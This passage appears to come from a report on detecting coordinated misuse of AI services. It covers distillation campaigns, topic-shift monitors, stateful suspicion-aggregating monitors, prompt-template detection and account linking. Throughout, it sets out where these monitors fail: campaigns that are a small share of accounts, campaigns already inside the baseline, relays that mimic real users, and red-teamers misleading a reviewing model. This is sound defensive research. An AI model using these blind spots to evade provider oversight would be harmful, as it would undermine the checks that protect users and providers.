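The second test matters more because repeatedly adjusting a detector on the same 24 weeks can make it look better than it is. Khilar recorded 184 predictions over the whole project before running the experiments, and 74 of them failed.

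### From accounts to a suspicious group

The monitor goes through five steps each week:

1. **Make a fingerprint of each account.** A language model turns each message into an embedding. The program then applies 300 random probes. Each probe turns a message into an arrow of length 1, whose direction depends on the embedding, and adds up the account's arrows. If the account keeps returning to one subject, many arrows point the same way and the sum is long. If its subjects vary, the arrows mostly cancel out. The 300 sums are the account's topic fingerprint.
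2. **Compare it with recent traffic.** The program subtracts the fingerprint that the same number of ordinary messages from the previous four weeks would give on average. It then scales the result by the usual variation, much as a z-score does. A subject that has been popular all month therefore no longer looks unusual.
3. **Look for accounts that deviate together.** The program compares every pair of accounts and finds the strongest pattern they share. This gives each account a weight. The fewest accounts that together carry half the weight become the suspicious group.
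4. **Score the group.** The score is high if the group's messages are concentrated on one broad subject but contain few near-copies of each other.
5. **Compare the score with past weeks.** The monitor raises an alarm if the score is higher than in 99% of past windows.

For one probe ω, the sum in the first step is

ρ(ω) = e^(−iω·φ(x₁)) + e^(−iω·φ(x₂)) + … + e^(−iω·φ(xₙ))

where φ(x₁) is the embedding of the account's first message, n is the number of messages, and each term is one arrow.

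The third step also compares each account with itself, so one person who asks heavily about a single topic can outweigh a whole campaign. Suppose 50 campaign accounts each deviate from normal traffic by 1 unit towards maths, and one chemistry student deviates by 10 units towards chemistry. The strength of a pattern is the sum of the squared deviations along it. The campaign's strength is 50 × 1² = 50 and the student's is 10² = 100, so the program picks the student's pattern.

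Khilar's remedy, called hollowing, removes each account's comparison with itself and scales all deviations to the same length. The student shares a direction with nobody, so the student's strength falls to 0. Each campaign account still shares its direction with 49 others, so the campaign has a strength of 49. Another version, here called multi-group, checks up to 20 shared patterns instead of only the strongest and keeps the highest score.

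### Results on the development weeks

The plain version of the monitor, without hollowing, caught most campaigns that focused on one subject. The table compares it with three other methods: a test of whether the week's traffic as a whole had shifted, MMD, and a test of each account separately. The alarm thresholds for all four were set from the previous eight weeks, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%.

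| Campaign | Plain monitor | Whole-traffic test | MMD | One account at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-written maths problems | 93% | 71% | 60% | 1% or less |
| Machine-written coding problems | 62% | 46% | 32% | 0% |
| Machine-written general instructions | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Real prompts on one narrow subject | 12% | 4% | 27% | 0% |
| Random real prompts | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
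| False alarms | 0.7% | 4.1% | 11.6% | 5.3% |

Judging accounts one at a time was almost useless, as expected when each account sends an ordinary number of messages. Every method almost entirely failed to detect campaigns on many subjects. The exact figures are uncertain because the plain monitor's result on maths problems varied from 79% to 93% across four runs.

MMD gave false alarms on only 0.3% of windows when Liu, Guo and Dong tested it on fixed datasets. In the real weeks tested here, the rate was 11.6%, or about one false alarm every nine weeks. The difference is probably due mainly to drift, which the fixed datasets did not contain. The plain monitor is less sensitive to drift because its score compares two properties of the same small group, and most drift affects both. Khilar then set the limits with hindsight, which a real provider could not do, so that each method had exactly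 1% false alarms. With those limits, the plain monitor caught 80% of the maths campaigns, the whole-traffic test 70% and MMD 58%.

When the plain monitor raised an alarm, between 94% and 100% of the accounts in the suspicious group belonged to the campaign. But the group contained only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts, or roughly 6 to 15 out of 50. An investigator would have a reliable starting point but would still have to find most of the campaign's accounts.

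### Results on the untouched weeks

The frozen system did about as well on campaigns of maths problems in the 17 later weeks. The table also includes the method closest to a simple topic mix. This method counts the messages in each topic and compares the counts with those from recent weeks.

| What the window contained | Plain | Hollowed | Multi-group | Topic counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
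| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Campaign of maths problems | 86% | 100% | 97% | 61% |
| Campaign of random real prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Innocent benchmark run, 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% | 46% |
| Innocent benchmark run, 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% | 46% |

These windows held 64–252 accounts. Khilar repeated the test on all accounts that sent at least five messages in a week, a total of between 260 and 469. The three group-based versions then caught 90–100% of campaigns, with false-alarm rates of 0.5–2.5%. Topic counts caught 84%, but their false-alarm rate rose to 11.3%. Linking each message to the account that sent it therefore made a large difference, even though the monitor had no information about who owned the accounts.

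The false-alarm rates are rough because they are based on only 17 weeks, and all the false alarms came from two or three of those weeks. Detection was much less reliable when campaign accounts also sent ordinary messages. Of the three group-based versions, only the hollowed one caught any such campaigns in these weeks.

### Innocent benchmark runs

The last two rows of the table describe something a legitimate customer might do. GSM8K is a benchmark, a standard set of school maths questions for comparing models. A company choosing a model might send the whole set from several accounts. Such runs from 3 or 10 accounts triggered the plain monitor in 79–80% of the development weeks, about as often as real distillation would. Runs of MMLU, a benchmark that covers many subjects, triggered it in only 2–7%.

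Khilar had designed the score to recognise machine-written data, from which developers have usually removed duplicates. Later tests contradicted the idea that it works this way. The monitor caught 94% of campaigns that used human-written maths questions but only 79% of those that used machine-written ones, and adding rephrased copies of each problem barely reduced detection. It appears to detect any group of accounts that concentrates on a subject few others are asking about. A provider can therefore infer from an alarm that a group is unusual, but not that it is doing anything wrong.

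A provider could approve known benchmark customers in advance or exclude well-known test questions. That would remove some false alarms, but an innocent group with an unfamiliar set of questions would still look the same as a campaign.

### The limit set by lookalikes

If an innocent group behaves exactly like a campaign, no improvement in the detector can separate them. Khilar turns this into a simple bound. Let π be the fraction of campaign-free weeks in which such a lookalike appears, and α the false-alarm rate that the provider will accept. Then

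detection rate ≤ α / π

Suppose a lookalike appears in 10% of weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks without a campaign. In 1,000 such weeks, the lookalike appears in 100 and the provider accepts 10 false alarms. Detection is best when all 10 fall in those 100 weeks, so that the monitor raises an alarm in 10% of them. Because the monitor can't distinguish a real campaign from the lookalike, it also raises an alarm in at most 10% of weeks with a real campaign.

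| Weeks with a lookalike | Detection limit at 1% false alarms | Detection limit at 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 2% | 10% |
| Every week | 1% | 5% |

The bound applies to every test that uses only the messages and the accounts that sent them. To do better, the provider has to accept more false alarms or find another kind of evidence that differs between the two groups, such as payment data.

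However, the bound rests on strict assumptions. The lookalike's messages must follow the same probabilities as the campaign's in every respect, including how they are spread over accounts, and must be independent of everything else that week. A benchmark run from 3 accounts does not meet the first condition for a campaign run from 50, and the hollowed version distinguished the two fairly often. The bound is most likely to matter when a campaign passes on real customers' requests, because its messages are then those of ordinary users.

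### Why limits must come from whole past weeks

All these results depend on setting the alarm limit correctly. Khilar first used a fixed limit based on early weeks, with an intended false-alarm rate of 1%, but 12% of later campaign-free weeks triggered an alarm. Later weeks contained more extreme users, and the traffic as a whole had drifted.

A common statistical shortcut is to create artificial innocent weeks by drawing accounts at random from the past. This removes the coordination that the limit has to allow for. If 30 students all ask about the same homework in one week of October, a program that draws a few hundred accounts at random from the whole year will probably pick one or two of them, or none. The artificial weeks then contain no homework groups, so the limit is too low for the real weeks that do. In the simulation with image-classifier users, this shortcut gave one detector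 a false-alarm rate of 31% and another 100%. When Khilar drew whole past windows instead, the rate for the full set of tests was 0.6%.

The monitor therefore has to score each past week as it happened, with its homework groups and trends intact. It also compares each of those weeks with the four weeks before it, as it does with the current week, so that every score uses the same kind of baseline.

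The provider must still decide how much history to use, and both options Khilar tested have a drawback. The eight weeks before mid-April contain no tax deadline. The full history contains one for each year, but its older weeks come from when the service had different users. A provider with only one score per week would also need about 100 weeks of history to estimate a limit that the score exceeds in one week out of 100.

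Khilar got more scores by drawing 40 windows from each week. But windows from the same week share the same news and holidays, so they add less information than independent windows would. In one test on the development weeks, the hollowed version raised no false alarms in 960 windows. If all the windows were independent, the true rate would almost certainly be below about 0.3%, but if only the 24 weeks are treated as independent, it could be as high as 12%.

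The amount of benign coordination can change over time. To measure it, Khilar shuffled the messages among accounts, which removes any coordination, and took the ratio of the strongest shared pattern in real weeks to the strongest in shuffled ones. A ratio of 1 means that accounts are no more coordinated than expected by chance. The ratio was 1.14 on the development weeks and 2.22 on the untouched weeks. The two periods came from the same service only months apart, so a provider would need to repeat the measurement regularly. Khilar advises providers to expect about twice the false-alarm rate they aim for.

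### When the campaign is already in the baseline

Like MMD, this monitor can mistake a campaign that is already in its baseline for normal traffic. Khilar tested this with campaigns that had grown steadily over the previous eight weeks, and compared them with campaigns of the same final size that began suddenly. On the untouched weeks, every version became much weaker:

| Version | Sudden start | Already growing in the baseline |
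| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain, limit from the previous eight weeks | 79% | 32% |
| Plain, limit from all earlier weeks | 80% | 2% |
| Hollowed | 98% | 32% |
| Multi-group | 89% | 0% |

The earlier contamination affects the monitor in two ways. First, the campaign's subject becomes part of recent traffic, so the accounts' fingerprints deviate less from normal. Second, the campaign raises the scores of some of the past weeks used to set the alarm limit, so the limit rises too.

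A longer history offers only limited protection. The limit is the score that only 1% of past windows exceed, so contaminated windows can determine it once they make up more than 1% of the history. In a history of 31 weeks, a single fully contaminated week is about 3%, so it can determine the limit even though it would hardly change the average.

Keeping a baseline that predates the campaign helps somewhat. On the development weeks, the plain monitor's detection rate fell from 95% to 12% when the campaign had grown gradually, and a baseline frozen from early weeks raised it to 44%. But that baseline gave a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, because ordinary traffic had changed since then. Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies alongside the current baseline and checking how the alarm limit changes over time. A provider that discovers a past campaign should also remove that campaign's accounts from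 the baseline, although accounts from undetected campaigns will remain.

### When the campaign is a small share of accounts

The campaigns in these tests were unusually large relative to the traffic around them. The 50 accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in most test windows, and at least 11% in the largest ones. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 would be 0.05%. Anthropic reported distillation campaigns that used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If all of them were active in the same week, they would make up 0.24% of the accounts on a service with 10 million.

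To test smaller shares, Khilar combined accounts from different weeks into larger groups and kept the campaign at 50 accounts. Even with limits chosen in hindsight to give 1% false alarms, the plain monitor quickly lost its ability to detect the campaign:

| Accounts in the window | Campaign share of accounts | Detected by the plain monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 20% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% |
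| 2,500 | 2% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% |

The program failed because it selected the wrong accounts, as more and more innocent groups shared stronger patterns than the campaign did. When Khilar gave the program the correct 50 accounts, their score was above the alarm limit at every size, so the campaign was still detectable.

The multi-group version largely solved this problem because it also checks patterns other than the strongest one. With limits set in hindsight, it found 93–100% of campaigns that kept to one subject, even at a share of 0.5%. With limits that a provider could have set in advance, the best false-alarm rate was 5%, and it found 53–100% of such campaigns at shares of around 1%. That rate means two or three false alarms a year, which some providers might accept. But the rate would probably be higher on real traffic of that size, because these windows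 combined accounts from different weeks, which breaks up homework groups and trends just as the random draws did.

For these reasons, Khilar considers none of the detectors usable at shares of 2.5% or below. Detection might be easier or harder in real weeks with thousands of accounts than in the combined weeks. WildChat has too few active accounts in any week to settle this, but the providers' own logs could.

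## Combining topic shifts with suspicion scores and account links

An alarm about a topic doesn't identify the accounts behind the change or their purpose. In the companion chat example, the campaign sent 200 of the week's 690 messages on the topic, and ordinary users sent the other 490. A provider that banned everyone who sent such messages would mostly ban innocent people.

Suspicion scores and account links can narrow this down. A suspicion score is a program's estimate of how likely a conversation or account is to involve misuse. Account links tie accounts to one operator through payment, network, device or other metadata.

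A suspicion score that is too weak to use alone can become useful after a topic alarm. Suppose a program flags half of the campaign's accounts but also 1% of ordinary ones. If 10 of the week's 2,000 active accounts belong to the campaign, the program flags about 5 of them and about 20 ordinary accounts, so only one flag in five is correct. But if the provider looks only at accounts that used companion chat that week, and 100 of those are ordinary, the program flags about 5 campaign accounts and about 1 ordinary one.

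This calculation assumes that the program makes mistakes equally often on every topic, which is unlikely. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with ratings by Claude, which they treated as correct. The two agreed fairly well across clusters (a correlation of 0.71), but the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and they often wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. More requests for help with CVs during graduation season would therefore bring more flags even if misuse did not increase. The provider has to know each topic's usual flag rate as well as its usual share of conversations.

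### The search-engine spam network

Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping conversations by subject, lets an analyst colour the clusters by size, growth rate or safety classifier score. An analyst can therefore look at topic growth and suspicion in the same view.

Tamkin and colleagues describe a case in which Clio found a large cluster of many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Authorised staff investigated the accounts and concluded that they were automated and working together to produce spam on the free version of Claude. Coordinated abuse does break the rules, so Anthropic removed the accounts. They probably belonged to the same network that staff found in September 2024 through its similar prompt structures.

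The network stood out because many accounts made the same narrow kind of request. Tamkin and colleagues do not mention sudden growth in the topic, and they give no figures for the network's size or how long it had been active. Monitoring topic shares might have detected the network if the topics were narrow enough, but in a broad marketing topic its requests could easily have been hidden among those of ordinary businesses.

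Clio exposed two other networks in a similar way. In one, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic does not generally ban an account for a single violation of that kind, but it removed these because they were coordinated. In the other, heavy traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude. Several of the networks used formats that a simple text-matching search would have missed, but Clio grouped them by similarity of meaning.

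Anthropic also used Clio to look for misuse in the months before the 2024 US elections. Claude picked out conversations about politics and voting, and Clio then clustered them. Most of the clusters Tamkin and colleagues describe were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Staff examined others more closely and removed some accounts, mostly for producing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules forbid. This approach works only if the provider already knows which subject to watch.

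When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it switches off the rule that discards clusters with few accounts and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to individual accounts. It does not ban accounts automatically on the basis of a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues explain that a cluster can include innocent users and that Clio cannot determine what a user intends.

### Adding up weak suspicion

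Clio's investigators worked on conversations that had already taken place. A stateful monitor, by contrast, keeps evidence from earlier sessions and accounts and uses it to judge each new request as it arrives. In May 2026, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, presented one that works as follows:

1. **Score.** A language model rates the new request for suspicion from 0 to 1, using only the conversation it belongs to.
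2. **Assign.** The program turns the conversation into an embedding and compares it with the centres of the existing clusters. It adds the conversation to the nearest cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
3. **Add up.** Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates. The program adds up the highest scores, which can come from different accounts.
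4. **Escalate.** If the total passes a limit, or if the new request is suspicious in itself, a language model reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious conversations. It then decides whether to allow the request.

Suppose the program escalates a cluster when its five highest scores add up to more than 2, and the cluster contains requests from five accounts that each score 0.45. A monitor that refuses only requests scoring above 0.9 would allow all five. But their scores add up to 2.25, so the program sends them to the language model to be read together.

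The clusters make this fast enough for live traffic because the program compares each new request only with the cluster centres. Regrouping all past conversations for each request would take time proportional to the square of their number. The monitor added very little delay for about 99% of requests.

#### Results

In the test attack, a system of AI agents divided cybersecurity exercises into ordinary-looking subtasks and carried them out in separate conversations. Brown and colleagues mixed these conversations with 10 or 100 times as many benign ones from records of coding agents and web assistants. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with new benign traffic. The standard monitor, which judged one conversation at a time, used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

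| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations wrongly refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The standard monitor had to refuse 9.01% of benign conversations to match the recall of the more sensitive setting. Brown and colleagues also counted the harmful steps an attack completed before the first refusal, using the attack's full length if the monitor missed it. At the 99th percentile, the stateful monitor allowed 25.4 steps and the standard one 37.2. Both monitors missed more than 1% of attacks, so these figures partly reflect how long those attacks were.

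Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large. The table does not show this clearly because the false-positive rates differ. The monitor led by 6 to 12 percentage points with the smaller background and by about 11 with the larger one. Even the larger background was small compared with a real service's traffic. Attack conversations made up about 1% of the traffic, compared with 0.03% for the campaign in the earlier tax example.

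The false-positive rate of 1.47% is also high for a live service. One of the test streams had 272 attack conversations and 27,200 benign ones. At that rate, about 400 benign conversations would be wrongly refused, more than the number of attack conversations. With a million benign conversations a day, 14,700 would be wrongly refused. A provider would probably want to use such a monitor to choose cases for review rather than to refuse requests outright.

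Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. Their more than 100,000 attempts, across 2,985 sessions, revealed that related requests sometimes ended up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, and that ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's list for too long, which caused false positives. Brown and colleagues responded by checking several related clusters for each request and removing duplicates from the lists.

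The exercise also showed that the monitor helps against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. People who use them tend to reuse variants of the same text, even after switching accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but not as a single conversation grew longer. It also caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which testers tried to mislead the reviewing model.

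#### How this differs from a topic alarm

The stateful monitor groups requests by subject, as a topic mix does, but it responds to suspicion scores rather than growth in a subject. The eightfold rise in tax questions before the US filing deadline would not trigger it if each question scored close to zero. For the same reason, it would probably have missed the dating-app network, whose messages resembled ordinary companion chat. If each message scored 0.01, the five highest scores would add up to only 0.05, however many millions of messages the studio sent.

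A provider could therefore use both methods. Growth in a topic can reveal a large campaign even when its messages look innocent, and accumulated suspicion scores can reveal a small campaign whose messages look slightly suspicious. Neither method works well for a small campaign whose messages look entirely ordinary.

### What exposed the espionage and distillation campaigns

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools as one source of leads, along with the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. The company's investigators then work out what the actor was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was.

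The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 closely resembled the attack in Brown and colleagues' test. Suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets around the world. According to Brown and colleagues, a separate program divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the campaign later by combining evidence from separate sessions. The topic mix would probably not have revealed it, because many customers do legitimate security work and an operation against thirty targets would need a great deal of traffic to stand out among them.

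The distillation campaigns of 2026 were much larger, but they differed greatly in how much each account sent. The last column of this table comes from dividing the other figures in Anthropic's September report:

| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
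| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

#### Alibaba

Alibaba's campaign is the largest that Anthropic has measured, with over 151 million exchanges. Alibaba inserted a fixed prompt into each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and used the results to train its Qwen models.

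That prompt would have been an excellent clue. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* states that the prompt linked the accounts, but Anthropic's report describes the prompt without saying that it did. The report explains only in general terms how the company finds such campaigns. Staff use metadata and signs of irregular activity to identify accounts that belong to proxy networks, then try to attribute the activity to an organisation so they can act against the whole operation instead of banning accounts one by one.

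The topic mix might have revealed this campaign, but only near its peak. In the earlier example of a large coding topic, a campaign needed 240,000 extra conversations a day to stand out. At ten exchanges per conversation, Alibaba's peak would be about 300,000 conversations a day, though not all of its requests were about coding. Counting messages per account would have been simpler. Sending 860 messages a day is very unusual for a consumer chat account, but a business with Claude built into its software could easily send that many.

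#### Moonshot

Moonshot's traffic was very different because it consisted of requests relayed from the company's own customers. Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Most of the 5,380 accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and each sent only about six requests a day.

Anthropic does not say which signal exposed this relay. As far as the report indicates, the requests shared no fixed prompt. The topic mix alone would probably not have revealed them, since real customers' requests may resemble those of Claude's other users. If the two sets of requests matched in every respect, the lookalike bound would also apply to any other test of the messages.

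Khilar calls relays the hard case but did not simulate one. Relay accounts might still differ from ordinary ones. An account's conversations might be less coherent than one person's if the relay mixes many customers' sessions in it, or they might concentrate on fewer subjects if the relay forwards only the most valuable requests.

#### The earlier campaigns

Anthropic gave more detail about the campaigns it disclosed in February 2026. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns. Request metadata led investigators to individual researchers at the company. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of various types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation, but the metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Other AI companies sometimes confirmed seeing the same actors.

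DeepSeek's campaign consisted of just over 150,000 exchanges, which could hardly have shown up in the topic mix. MiniMax's had over 13 million and produced a visible shift. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But ordinary customers also try new models on the first day, so the shift was much more informative to investigators who already knew which accounts belonged to MiniMax.

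Developers can also limit such campaigns without attributing them. Anthropic's later measures include showing only a summary of the model's reasoning and requiring some users to verify their identity. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. That figure measures how much data distillers obtained, not how many campaigns Anthropic detected.

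### Shared prompt templates

Several of these campaigns repeated the same text with small changes, and a provider can search for this repetition directly. *LPDetective* (Luo, Shen and Wu, 2025) describes a method that finds such templates without needing examples of misuse. It assumes that automated accounts reuse phrases and sentence structures much more than people do.

The program first groups messages by the sender's fingerprint, a set of technical features of the user. Within each group, it measures how different every pair of messages is:

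distance = number of edits needed to turn one message into the other / length of the longer message

An edit adds, removes or replaces one character. "Write a review of Hotel A" and "Write a review of Hotel B" are each 25 characters long and differ by one edit, so their distance is 1/25, or 0.04. The program then repeatedly merges the closest messages into clusters. It defines the distance between two clusters as the distance between their least similar pair of messages, which prevents a chain of small differences from joining unlike messages.

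Finally, the program turns each cluster into a pattern that keeps the shared words and replaces the parts that vary with a wildcard. The hotel example would become "Write a review of Hotel" followed by anything. A keyword index lets the program check a new message against only the patterns that might fit it. Since the patterns apply to all new messages, the program can also find a template from one user's messages in another's.

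Luo and colleagues tested the method on 118,000 messages sent to Microsoft's Bing Copilot on one day in March 2024. It found 93.4% of the messages from bots, and 94.6% of its detections were correct. The method took 0.294 seconds, compared with 52 seconds for the best rival, a neural network. One pattern came from a bot that repeatedly posed as an Amazon seller and asked for an advertising plan, changing only the product.

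These figures rely on labels from Bing's existing detection rules, which use signals such as mouse movements and the reputation of internet addresses. The test therefore measures how well the templates agree with those rules, and a bot that the rules missed would count as a person. Bots sent 28% of the messages in the test, and the results imply that the program wrongly matched about 2.1% of messages from people. If bots sent only 1% of messages and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than a third of the detections would be correct.

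A template is also weak evidence of intent, because viral picture prompts and innocent benchmark runs repeat the same text or format. Luo and colleagues wanted to stop bots from wasting computing power, so they treated any automated use as a problem. A provider that sells automated access needs a reason beyond automation to suspect misuse.

Template detection would almost certainly have found Alibaba's fixed prompt, and probably the repeated data-analyst prompt from the February campaigns. It would have been much less useful against Moonshot's relay. Because it compares characters, it also misses requests that mean the same thing in different words. Clio's embeddings can group these requests together.

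### What account links add

Linking accounts lets the provider compare a campaign's messages with the linked accounts' traffic instead of all traffic. The companion chat campaign made up 2% of all messages and barely stood out. Once the provider links the campaign's 10 accounts, it can see that all 200 of their messages are companion chat, when about 10 would be normal. But an honest companion app might look the same. In the dating-app case, the decisive facts were that one studio ran more than 20 apps and advertised them as fully human.

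Metadata often identifies only an intermediary. Anthropic traced one account's logins to proxies also used by an account farm it had already banned. The account was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Some accounts in one of Alibaba's two pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Treating every account on a proxy network as part of one campaign would group together several operators and customers with no connection to any of them.

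Some access routes also remove the metadata. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI warned in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies that some requests arrive through third-party aggregators, which automatically obscure information about the user. The provider may then be able to link only some of a campaign's accounts.

#### From some of the accounts to nearly all

When some of a campaign's accounts are known, the content of their messages can help find the rest. Khilar tested this with the artificial campaigns in WildChat. The program started with 30% of a campaign's accounts and looked for others whose topics deviated from normal traffic in the same direction. It recovered 96–100% of the campaign's accounts.

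That total includes the accounts already known at the start. In a campaign of 50 accounts, the provider would start with 15 and end with 48 to 50, so the program would have found at least 33 of the 35 unknown accounts. Without known accounts to start from, Khilar's monitor flagged a group containing only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts.

The result depends on two conditions that a provider would not normally meet. Khilar set the thresholds with hindsight, and the program used the actual number of accounts in the campaign. Without that number, a provider would not know when to stop adding accounts. If the campaign was about maths, the program might go on to add students with the same homework.

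Even so, the two methods could support each other. Payment records might reveal 15 accounts, and the messages might then lead investigators to the rest. Or investigators might flag a group from its messages and then compare the payment records of only those accounts. Khilar recommends combining the methods in both directions and having people review the results.

#### Testing a suspected link

When metadata is missing, the provider can also run an experiment. Khilar suggests slowing down a flagged group of accounts during randomly chosen periods and checking whether its work moves to other accounts at those times. Because the provider chooses the periods at random, a holiday or news event is unlikely to produce the same pattern.

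Something similar happened when Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. But a ban happens only once, so a rise in traffic elsewhere could have another cause. Repeating a slowdown at random times gives stronger evidence.

In Khilar's simulations, the test detected every campaign that moved its work to other accounts. But it also raised an alarm in 82–98% of runs with an innocent team whose software automatically switched to a backup account. The test can therefore show that accounts work together, but not that they do anything wrong. The test slows down any innocent customers in the flagged group. A version with twelve one-week periods takes almost three months.

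## Whether the shift comes before the harm

A slowdown test that takes almost three months can confirm that accounts work together, but many attacks end long before then. To prevent harm, an alarm must come early enough for the provider to act on it. The detection delay is the time from the start of a campaign to the alarm, and the lead time is the time from the alarm to the harm. If a campaign starts on March 1, the alarm goes off on March 20 and the harm occurs on March 30, the detection delay is 19 days and the lead time is 10 days. If the harm occurs on March 10 instead, the lead time is minus 10 days.

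### Where the time goes

To stop a campaign, a provider has to collect a full window of traffic, gather enough evidence to raise an alarm, have people review the alarm, and act. The first two steps make up the detection delay. Review and action then use up the lead time.

In the companion chat example, the provider checks its traffic in one-week windows. A campaign that starts at a random moment runs for 3.5 days on average before the first window closes, so that window contains about half a week of its messages. The first window with a full week of the campaign's messages closes an average of 10.5 days after the campaign starts. The campaign's z-score would be about 1 at the first check and 2.1 at the second.

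A service that receives a million messages a day collects 1,500, the size of the larger MMD windows, in about two minutes. But use varies with the hour and the weekday, so a provider has good reason to compare whole days or weeks. If it checked the most recent seven days every morning, it would wait at most a day for the next window to end, but more frequent checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. Monitors that assess each request as it arrives, such as Brown and colleagues' stateful monitor, avoid this delay.

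Review time depends on the number of alarms. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* estimates that the multi-group version of its monitor would flag about 160 innocent accounts a week on a service with 100,000 accounts. At half an hour per account, these alone would take 80 hours, a full working week for two reviewers. With only one reviewer, the backlog would grow by about 80 accounts a week.

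Banning an account is quick but may not end the campaign. After Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts, Anthropic had to deal with those too.

### Which harms leave time for a warning

How much time a provider has to detect misuse before the harm occurs depends on how the use of AI leads to that harm. Some misuse prepares for a harm that comes later. A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September 2026 report used AI to build target lists, register internet domains and set up servers for phishing, all before the emails could go out. The researcher who planned experiments with bird flu spent several weeks doing so. In such cases, an alarm can come before the harm, but neither operation would have needed enough traffic to shift the mix of topics on a large service.

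Much of the preparation may also take place outside the AI service. One member of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it, ran a program that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys. This person used that program and stolen developer tokens to gain access in most of their confirmed breaches. The search relied on a standard scanning tool, so it probably left few traces in Claude's usage logs.

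In other cases, the harm happens while the AI is being used. Anthropic describes an attack in which suspected ShinyHunters members went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. In another breach, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In a third, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. On average, a weekly check would come about three and a half days after a three-hour attack, and even a daily check would usually come too late.

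In some cases, such as distillation and the dating-app fraud, the harm grows with volume, so a late alarm still prevents part of it. At 170,000 messages a day, the dating-app studio sent about 1.2 million more for each week of delay.

A series of quick attacks can also resemble a harm that builds up over time. The ShinyHunters attackers used one stolen AI key for roughly three weeks, and their targets included a French retail chain and an identity platform. An alarm after one week would have come too late for anyone already robbed, but it might have protected later victims. A provider would probably have noticed the change more easily by comparing the key's traffic with its earlier traffic than by watching the whole service.

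### How long the evidence takes

If a campaign lasts for weeks, a monitor can combine evidence from each week. The best possible test divides the probability of each week's score with a campaign by its probability without one. It multiplies these weekly ratios together and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm. If α is 1%, the threshold is 100. Without a campaign, the expected product stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

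With a campaign, the logarithm of the product grows each week by an average of D, the information gap between campaign weeks and normal ones. This is where the formula from the earlier discussion of CUSUM comes from:

expected weeks ≈ ln(1/α) / D

For α = 1%, ln(1/α) is about 4.6. The table also includes a stricter false-alarm limit:

| Weekly information gap | Weeks at α = 1% | Weeks at α = 0.1% |
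| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 23 | 35 |

The companion chat campaign produces a gap of about 2, and a gap of 0.2 corresponds to a rise of about 0.6 standard deviations in the weekly score. Detection takes ten times as long when the gap is one tenth the size, but only 50% longer when the false-alarm limit is ten times stricter.

These times are far too long for the cloud attack. Three hours is 1/56 of a week, so at a gap of 2 per week, the test would gather less than 1% of the evidence it needs before the attack ended. To raise the alarm within three hours, it would have to gather evidence about 130 times as fast. Openly malicious requests or a known account might make that possible, but a modest change in the topic mix would not.

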